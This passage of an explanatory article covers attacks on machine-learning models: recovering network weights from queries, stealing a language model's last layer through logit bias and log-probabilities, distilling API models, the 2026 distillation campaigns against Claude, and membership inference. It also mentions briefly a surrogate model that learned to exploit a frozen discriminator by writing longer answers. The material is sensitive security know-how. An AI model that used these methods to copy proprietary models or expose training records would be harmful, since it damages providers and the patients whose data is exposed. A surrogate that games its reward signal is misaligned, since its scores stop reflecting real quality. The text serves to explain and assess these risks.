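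This gives the neuron's weights up to a constant factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter, since doubling the neuron's weights and bias and halving the multiplier leaves the output unchanged. The order in which the user lists a layer's neurons doesn't matter either. But the sign of the factor does matter because it determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active, and the user can't tell the sign from the bend, which looks the same either way.

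For a deep network, the attack runs roughly as follows:

1. Search along random lines through the input space for bends.
2. Measure the slopes on both sides of each bend to get a neuron's weights up to a factor.
3. Group the bends that come from the same neuron. In deeper layers, a single bend often reveals only some of the weights, because any neuron that is off in the previous layer hides the weight attached to it.
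4. Work out the sign for each neuron.
5. Use the recovered layer to compute the inputs to the next one, and start again.

Most of this work comes from cryptographers, who treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 weights using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computing. The time their method needed to find the signs of the weights grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and according to Liu and colleagues, it worked only on networks of up to about three layers.

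*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a much faster way to find the signs and applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. The experiment started from weights whose absolute values were already known, so it does not show that a user could recover all the weights from predictions alone. Liu and colleagues note that the existing method of finding those values failed in practice beyond the third layer.

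Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two problems. Sometimes the bends they had collected were not enough to determine every weight, and sometimes a bend caused by a deeper layer looked as if it came from the layer under attack. After fixing both, they extracted networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. These networks had only eight neurons per layer, so the digit classifier had roughly 7,000 weights and the classifier of small colour photos had roughly 25,000, nearly all in the first layer. The copies had a relative error of at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

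The attack may work on wider or deeper networks with more effort, but it also requires conditions that few real services would meet. The attacker has to know the architecture, be able to send any real numbers as input, and receive the complete raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic. The hospital's X-ray service would probably accept images with a fixed number of grey levels and return a rounded percentage, so a user couldn't make the tiny input changes needed to measure a slope, or see their effects.

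### Recovering a network from its labels

Cryptographers have also done this with label-only output, even though a label contains no slopes to measure. The user works instead with the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer changes from, say, "3" to "8". In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The user finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving, as in the logistic regression, then follows the boundary until it bends and measures its direction on both sides of the bend.

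*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reported the first attack of this kind that aims to match the original on essentially all inputs. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 weights, but its running time grew exponentially. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) removed the exponential growth in theory. However, its experiments on trained networks used some internal values taken directly from the model, which a real attacker couldn't do.

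*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) presented the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks, using a more efficient way to find the signs. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the decision boundary on the side where the neuron is active, so across many bends the boundary's alignment with those weights varies more on that side. The attacker can calculate this variation from measurements already collected. In a test with 50 bends per neuron, the method got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the previous method.

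Ito and colleagues then attacked four networks with 16 neurons per hidden layer, trained on images of digits or clothing:

| Training images | Hidden layers | Queries | Time to recover weights, apart from signs | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.5% |
| Clothing | 4 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100.0% |
| Digits | 6 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.9% |
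| Clothing | 6 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.7% |

The times don't include collecting the bends, which takes nearly all the queries. Each network has about 14,000 weights. At Google's minimum price in 2016, the queries would have cost about $2.7 million for a network with four hidden layers and $53 million for one with six. The agreement figures come from tests on random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes, and the copies omit neurons that noise rarely or never activates, so agreement on real images could be lower.

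*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop a label-only attack. Such a neuron rarely switches, so it produces almost no bends, and finding a bend gets exponentially harder with depth. The paper proposed recovering the neuron's weights together with those of the next layer. None of the four networks in the table had a neuron that was always on, so the experiments didn't test this.

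### The last layer of a language model

Carlini later started from the output instead of the input. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted one layer of language models that OpenAI sold access to.

A language model turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g(p). Its last layer multiplies this by a fixed matrix W to give a score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

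$$z(p) = W \cdot g(p)$$

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. For example, one of Meta's LLaMA models has a vocabulary of l = 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of h = 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of five tokens and h = 2. Each answer contains five logits but is a combination of the same two columns of W. Once a user has two answers that aren't multiples of each other, every later answer is a mixture of those two. So the number of independent answers, called the rank, equals h. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, a public model, the rank rose with each query until it reached 2,048, the model's true h, and then stopped rising.

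Computers store logits with small rounding errors, so no answer is an exact mixture of earlier ones. The attack therefore uses a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that separates a table of numbers into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the first h, so counting the sizes before the drop gives h. On GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of the official 768 because the model used only 757 dimensions.

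The same calculation recovers the last layer, but not uniquely: the user gets W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. Nobody can determine G from the outputs alone, because a model with the last layer W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · g(p) would give the same outputs. Most language models also rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how this confines the logits to an ellipsoid, whose shape narrows G down to rotations and reflections, roughly halving the number of unknowns in G.

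OpenAI's API didn't return all the logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Customers used this to steer the model towards or away from particular words. An attacker could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens and push them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a log-probability that the API returns, then for each of the four tokens i

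$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

because the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels. Each query thus reveals four logits relative to R, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
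| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiments and confirmed the sizes. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of ada and babbage for $16 in total, and later deleted them. They only estimated the cost for the other three models. Their headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is for the "instruct" version.

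OpenAI asked one group of researchers not to publish the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had independently found much the same attack. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimates the size at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 of queries. It also shows that the space of possible outputs differs between models and changes when a provider updates one, so customers could use this space to check which model is answering. The paper suggests that providers might leave the leak unfixed for this reason.

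OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already removed a shortcut useful to attackers in 2023, when it stopped letting customers request log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt. Carlini and colleagues proposed removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, among other options. A provider could also add extra dimensions of random noise to the last layer, so that an attacker would infer the wrong hidden size.

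All of these defenses have drawbacks or gaps. Removing logit bias deprives honest customers of a feature. If the provider keeps logit bias and hides only the log-probabilities, an attacker can adjust the bias on a token until the model just starts to choose it, then work out the token's logit from the bias required. The best version of this attack still worked but took 3.7 queries per logit, roughly fifteen times the quarter of a query needed with log-probabilities.

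Carlini and colleagues didn't see any immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. It reveals the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size, and might help with other attacks. But the last layer is a small part of the model. In the largest version of LLaMA they tested, it has 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%.

### How far this is from a frontier model

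Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the weights of any layer before the last, and listed five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't work on a language model. Cryptographers have since overcome some of these obstacles, at least on small test models, and much of that progress came in the second half of 2026.

Most modern language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their outputs curve gradually and have no sharp bends to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) measures the curvature, which depends on the direction of each neuron's weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) handles another common design, in which one half of each neuron controls how much of the other half gets through. It queries each input and its negative, then adds and subtracts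 the two answers to separate the parts.

Both attacks work on one component in isolation. The nearest result to a real language model is from December 2026. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a whole transformer block, the unit that language models stack many times over. A block first applies attention, in which several "heads" combine information from different tokens, and then passes the result through a feed-forward network. The user sees only the combined effect of the two, so the attack has to separate them:

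1. The user sends sequences that end in a token made up entirely of zeros. Every head then gives all the tokens equal weight, and the answers reveal the heads' combined effect.
2. The user sends single tokens. Attention has nothing to mix, so the user can calculate what enters the feed-forward network and recover that network's weights.
3. Knowing the feed-forward network, the user works backwards from the block's output to the output of attention, and separates the individual heads.
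4. The user adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy matches the answers as closely as possible.

Recovering the largest block, which had 1,049,088 weights, took 268,088 queries, about one for every four weights. Fewer queries than weights were enough because each answer was a list of 256 numbers, giving about 65 numbers per weight in total. The copy's outputs differed from the original's by 0.8% when the original ran in a common 16-bit format, and by far less at higher precision. All 72 runs on blocks of five sizes succeeded.

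The table compares the obstacles listed in 2024 with the position in December 2026.

| Obstacle in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Users send tokens, not arbitrary numbers | Unsolved. The attack on a full block needs arbitrary lists of numbers as input |
| Models use functions other than ReLU | Solved for single blocks |
| Attention, normalisation and other components | Solved for one block with random weights and no information about word order |
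| Models are far larger than anything extracted | About 1 million weights extracted, against 65 billion in the largest LLaMA model that Carlini and colleagues tested |
| Outputs have limited precision | Solved for one block |

Stacking blocks makes the weights harder to recover, because the user sees only the last block's output. Zheng and colleagues left this problem to future work, but they mention that Lin and colleagues extracted models with several layers in November 2026. Those models were small and synthetic, and the attack required extremely precise arithmetic and access to the internal vector at every position, which a commercial API doesn't provide. Zheng and colleagues also used randomly generated weights, and trained weights may be harder to recover. In the label-only attacks on ReLU networks, training made the signs harder to recover because neurons tended to point in similar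 directions.

When a frontier model returns only text, each output token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits. A model with 65 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, contains 260 billion bits, so a user would need at least 15 billion output tokens to determine them all, and probably far more, since most text is fairly predictable. A large customer could buy 15 billion tokens, but no published method turns text into the weights of even one inner layer of such a model.

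The obstacles are technical, and nobody has proved that they are permanent. Zheng and colleagues used AI assistants to check derivations and write code, and this kind of research may speed up as the assistants improve. For now, someone who wants a frontier model's abilities can more easily use distillation, which needs only ordinary text answers and doesn't recover the weights.

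## Can a user copy the model's behaviour without its weights?

If a model does one narrow task, a user can often train a good copy of it from its answers alone. Nobody has shown that this method can reproduce a whole frontier language model, though US companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of using it to improve their own models. In both cases, the result is a surrogate with its own weights that gives similar answers.

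### Distillation through an API

Suppose the software firm wants to stop paying the hospital for predictions. It could copy the pneumonia model in four steps:

1. The firm gathers X-rays, from public datasets or its own customers. It doesn't need a doctor to label them.
2. It sends them to the hospital's server and stores each answer next to its X-ray.
3. It takes a public image model and trains it to give the stored answers.
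4. It tests this surrogate on X-rays it held back.

The firm can then repeat the process, using its remaining queries on the X-rays that are hardest for its surrogate to classify. Researchers call this active learning. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) uses a version of it for language models. The attacker trains a Llama model with 8 billion weights on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about medicine, finance or law. The attacker then picks out terms from each answer, turns them into new questions and asks GPT-4.1 the ones that the surrogate is least certain about. The query budgets are small, from 100 to 2,000 queries.

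For a language model, step 3 usually means fine-tuning on the provider's text. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the provider's answer, training adjusts the surrogate's weights θ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where q is the probability that the surrogate gives to the provider's next token. A token to which the surrogate gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so training concentrates on the places where the surrogate would have written something else.

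In the original form of distillation, the student model learned the teacher's probability for every possible answer. This gave it more information than the teacher's chosen answers alone, because it included which wrong answers had relatively high probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers can't train a student this way because the API doesn't return the necessary probabilities.

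### Capability and fidelity

The test in step 4 can measure capability or fidelity. Capability is how well the surrogate does the task. Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the original model, including when the original is wrong.

Say the hospital's model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no X-ray diagnoses right, and so does the firm's copy. If the two models make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100. If none of their mistakes overlap, they agree on only 80. The copy is equally capable in both cases, but its fidelity is much higher in the first.

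A firm that copies a model only to stop paying for it needs capability, and would be happy for the copy to make fewer mistakes than the original. A fraudster who copies a bank's fraud detector to find the fraud it misses needs fidelity, meaning agreement with the original, though perhaps not much. Tramèr and colleagues mention attacks that aimed for only about 80% agreement, which was enough for inputs that fooled the copy to fool the original too. Dai and Dong measure agreement with GPT-4.1, so a surrogate that corrected one of GPT-4.1's mistakes would score lower.

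### What learning theory says

Tramèr and colleagues also observe that model extraction is a kind of learning with membership queries, which theorists had studied long before prediction services existed. The learner chooses inputs, sees the value of an unknown function on each, and has to produce a function that closely matches the unknown one.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some algorithm can do this for every f in the class. For any error ε and failure probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce an h such that

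$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[h(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where D is the distribution of inputs that matter. The number of queries and the amount of computation may grow only polynomially with the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ.

If the hospital's model belongs to such a class, the algorithm can copy it through any interface that answers enough queries accurately. To prevent this, the hospital can limit the number of queries it answers or give some wrong answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) uses active-learning algorithms to extract linear and non-linear classifiers from their answers alone. It also examines a defence that fails against ordinary learning algorithms, and concludes that a provider might have to give up some accuracy to prevent extraction.

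Learning theory also gives a number of queries that is always enough, if one ignores the computing. When there are |H| possible functions, any candidate that matches f on

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

random inputs will, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error of at most ε. Take the logistic regression with 21 weights, each stored in 32 bits. There are at most 2⁶⁷² such models, so with ε and δ both at 1%, about 47,000 answers are enough. For a language model with 65 billion weights at 4 bits each, the formula gives 18 trillion.

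Neither figure is a realistic estimate of the effort needed to copy a model. A user with precise confidence scores can solve for the logistic regression after 21 queries, so the formula can greatly overestimate the difficulty. It can also greatly underestimate it, because finding a candidate that matches all the answers may take an infeasible amount of computation. For example, a large enough neural network can carry out the steps of a cipher, and if the cipher is secure, nobody can feasibly learn that network from queries. Networks therefore range from easy to practically impossible to learn, and theory doesn't establish where a network trained on human writing falls in that range.

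### The link to program obfuscation

Cryptographers have asked whether a provider could hand over a program and still hide as much as an interface would. An obfuscator turns a program into a scrambled one that computes the same function. It achieves virtual black-box security if anyone with the scrambled program can efficiently compute only what they could also efficiently compute by querying the original. With such an obfuscator, the hospital could publish its model in scrambled form and reveal no more than its server would.

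No obfuscator can do this for every program. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, proved it by constructing functions that defeat every obfuscator. The idea is easiest to see with two programs that share two long random passwords, α and β:

- The first program returns β if its input is α, and zero otherwise.
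- The second program takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

A user who can only send queries will almost certainly not guess α, so they can't tell the first program from one that always returns zero. But anyone with working copies of both programs can run the second on the first and get a 1. This works even if the programs are scrambled, because scrambled programs must still give the same outputs.

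The trick depends on functions that nobody can learn from queries. If a user could reconstruct a function by querying it, the code would reveal nothing more, so an obfuscator would have nothing to hide. An interface therefore protects a learnable model only while the provider limits the number of accurate answers, but for a model that isn't learnable, it may protect secrets that even obfuscated weights would reveal.

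Barak and colleagues' result is a reason to prefer an interface to releasing obfuscated weights, but it doesn't tell a provider how much a copy would cost. They built their functions to resist obfuscation, and a trained model may look nothing like them. The theory also separates polynomial from exponential computation, whereas a provider wants to know whether a copy costs $3,000 or $300 million. Nor does it account for the fact that copiers start from a model that is already capable and care only about the inputs that are useful to them.

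### Experiments on copying language models

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna and colleagues copied services built on BERT, a Google language model that developers adapted to tasks such as judging sentiment or answering questions about a passage. They sent nonsensical queries, made of random words arranged by a few simple rules for each task, and fine-tuned their own BERT on the answers. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, they made copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals.

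The copies and the originals both started from BERT, so the attackers needed to reproduce only what fine-tuning had added. They had more trouble copying a question-answering model that could reply that a question had no answer. It gave that reply to 97.2% of the random queries and 78.6% of those that used Wikipedia text, so the copy learned little about questions that do have answers. But an attacker can discard most of these replies.

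General-purpose chatbots are harder to copy than they first appeared. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the copies' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on more targeted tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The copies imitated ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but lacked its factual knowledge.

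Models that write out their reasoning are somewhat easier to copy, because a long worked solution shows the student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Its accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they also made it reason for longer. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

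This may be consistent with the results from 2023. The Qwen model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and 1,000 examples can't have taught it much more. They probably taught it to use what it had already learned, by working through a problem at length and checking its steps. The same examples would presumably do little for a model that had never learned algebra.

Another weakness of ordinary distillation is that the surrogate learns only from the provider's text, so it is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the surrogate writes its own answers and receives feedback on them. Someone with the teacher's probabilities can easily compute that feedback, but a user with prediction-only access has to get it another way. The user can have the provider's model grade every attempt, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026)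 describes as effective but expensive.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a way to avoid the extra queries. They collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat once, then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell these answers from the surrogate's. The discriminator gives each answer a score D, and its training reduces

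$$-\ln \sigma\big(D(y_{\text{provider}}) - D(y_{\text{surrogate}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which becomes small when the provider's answer scores well above the surrogate's. The surrogate, meanwhile, uses the score of its own answer as a reward and learns to raise it. The two models have to train together. When Ye, Dong and colleagues froze the discriminator, the surrogate learned within about 300 steps to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens.

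The table gives scores from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with one of its own, on 500 test prompts. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7.

| Surrogate | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on the answers | Trained with the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
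| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The largest surrogate did become comparable to its teacher on this test, as Ye, Dong and colleagues conclude, but it was only 1.7 points behind before it was trained on any of GPT-5-Chat's answers. Because the test finds so little difference between GPT-5-Chat and an ordinary model with 14 billion weights, we can't learn much from it about whether the surrogate acquired GPT-5-Chat's harder skills. The surrogate's answers were also a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's, and graders may favour longer answers. Human judges preferred the new method's answers to those of the undistilled models and the ordinary copies, but they didn't compare them with GPT-5-Chat's.

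On prompts from other sources, plain fine-tuning sometimes made the copy worse. On one such set, it lowered the largest Qwen model's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while the discriminator method raised it to 50.4. The fine-tuned copy matched GPT-5-Chat's wording more closely, sharing more short phrases with it, but scored lower than the copy trained with the discriminator.

None of this was expensive. Training the largest surrogate took about 30 hours on 16 graphics processors. API prices vary by model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable. At that price, 200,000 answers of GPT-5-Chat's typical length would cost about $3,300.

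### The campaigns of 2026

Commercial developers can afford far more queries than academics. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms restrict using Claude to train competing systems.

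In June, Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to US senators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, and said it ran from April 22 to June 5.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
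| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The companies allegedly reached Claude through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts and mixed them with those of ordinary customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The campaigns in the February post average roughly 700 exchanges per account. In Alibaba's case the average is about 1,150, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily use that many, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaigns. (How providers detect such traffic, and how well it works, is a question about limits on the interface.)

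On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named the same four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

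These accusations combine things that the providers saw with conclusions that they or the agencies drew:

| Claim | What it rests on | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of linked accounts sent repetitive prompts about a few skills | Anthropic's own records of traffic, timing and payments | Observed, though only Anthropic can check the counts |
| Particular companies ran the accounts | IP addresses, request metadata that matched staff members' public profiles, reports from industry partners | Inferred, from fairly direct evidence |
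| The companies trained models on the answers | The content of the prompts, and timing that matched MiniMax's product plans | Inferred |
| Distillation is the core of the companies' strategy | The scale and sophistication of the campaigns | Inferred |
| The resulting models lack Claude's safeguards | General reasoning about how distillation works | Inferred |

The evidence about MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, as one would expect from a company collecting training data but not from most other customers.

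The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but these details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the stated period.

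### The replies

Alibaba had no comment on the June allegations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press (2026) asked them about the advisory.

The Chinese government has replied several times. In July, after US officials threatened sanctions, its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. In September, the ministry called distillation a common practice and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used it as a pretext to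 suppress Chinese companies.

Chinese officials were apparently more flexible in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. It made no concrete commitments.

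Chinese researchers have also described some of their distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Some Chinese developers clearly do train on the output of American models, but people dispute how much they do it, whether they break rules to do it, and how much it helps.

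### How much distillation contributed

An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside progress in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges doesn't settle this. Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totalled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had about 20 billion. But his estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed length, and at 1,000 tokens per exchange the total would be only about 16 billion. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Ye, Dong and colleagues used about as many for a model with 14 billion weights, but DeepSeek's flagship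 models are far larger.

Lambert's main argument in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is that developers use distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, mostly in an early stage, to show their own model what good reasoning looks like in a new area. The model then goes through a long period of reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from the results. The attempts have to be its own, so another company's model can't supply them. He thinks distillation has come to matter less as reinforcement learning has grown. He also notes that the best model to distill from is often a smaller one, not the strongest available.

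Lambert and the agencies contradict each other about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. The agencies may have evidence he hasn't seen, and he may know more about how long training takes. Moonshot could settle the question by publishing its training data, but it has little incentive to.

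Benchmark results are ambiguous too. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, a US think tank worried about distillation, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If the campaigns began in late 2024, as the advisory suggests, most of the narrowing came before them. Earlier distillation could have contributed, and the gap might have grown even more without the later campaigns. SCSP itself warns that the benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

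Distillation probably saved these companies a lot of time on particular skills where Claude was ahead, such as coding with tools, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason their models are good. A company that distils doesn't have to stay behind, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested in September that it does. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which at one point outperformed the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

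### What the user can do with a copy

The provider can close the software firm's account, but the surrogate is a file on the firm's own computers and will keep working. The firm has white-box access to it, and can retrain it for a new task or remove behaviour it learned from the original.

The firm can do most of what a recipient of the weights can do in transfer learning, but it starts from a worse model. The recipient gets layers trained on the hospital's own patients, including patterns that no query revealed. The firm has a public model adjusted to match the hospital model's answers on the X-rays it sent. If the firm wants to detect a rare disease that the hospital's model never reported on, its copy may be no better than the original public model.

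Withdrawing access still hurts a copier who wants to keep up with new versions of the model. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that it valued continued access, and a surrogate made from last year's model soon falls behind. Withdrawing access gives less protection to a hospital whose model changes little from year to year.

The provider's rules about use also don't carry over to a copy. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes an August 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers who had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An API provider can refuse a query about a weapon, but it can't inspect what somebody later builds from the answers to harmless-looking queries.

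Copies can spread further if their owners publish the weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models. Fortune reports that Cursor, an American company, used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. If Kimi learned something from Claude, some of it may now be in products whose makers never queried Claude, and Anthropic can't remove it by banning Moonshot's accounts.

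## What do predictions reveal about the training data?

Every useful prediction reflects the training data in some way. The hospital's model, for example, has to learn the features that X-rays of pneumonia share. Patients have more reason to worry when a prediction reveals something about one record. A user can sometimes work out that a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference, and can get some language models to output long passages of their training data almost word for word. The risk of exposing a record is generally higher when the model made several passes over a small dataset during training. Withholding the weights may not help much against membership inference, though researchers disagree about that.

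### Low loss as a clue

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses. For a classifier, the loss on one record is usually

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the hospital's model gives 99% to the correct diagnosis of an X-ray from its training data, and 70% to the correct diagnosis of a similar X-ray from elsewhere. The losses are 0.01 and 0.36. A user who has an X-ray and knows the diagnosis can send it to the server, calculate the loss from the confidence score, and guess that a low loss means the X-ray was in the training data.

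This produces many false alarms, because some X-rays are easy to diagnose and have a low loss anyway. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) reports that an early attack of this type on a classifier of small photos caught 99% of the training images but also wrongly flagged 44% of the others.

In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate attack using shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains. The attacker collects public data that resembles the private data and trains each shadow model on a known part of it. The attacker then trains another model to recognise how a shadow model's outputs differ between records that were in its training data and records that weren't. On records of Texas hospital patients, the attack found 86% of the training records, and 69%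 of the records it flagged were training records.

Half of the records in that test came from the training data, which made the attack look more reliable than it would usually be. If a share π of the candidates were in the training data, the share of flagged records that are correct is

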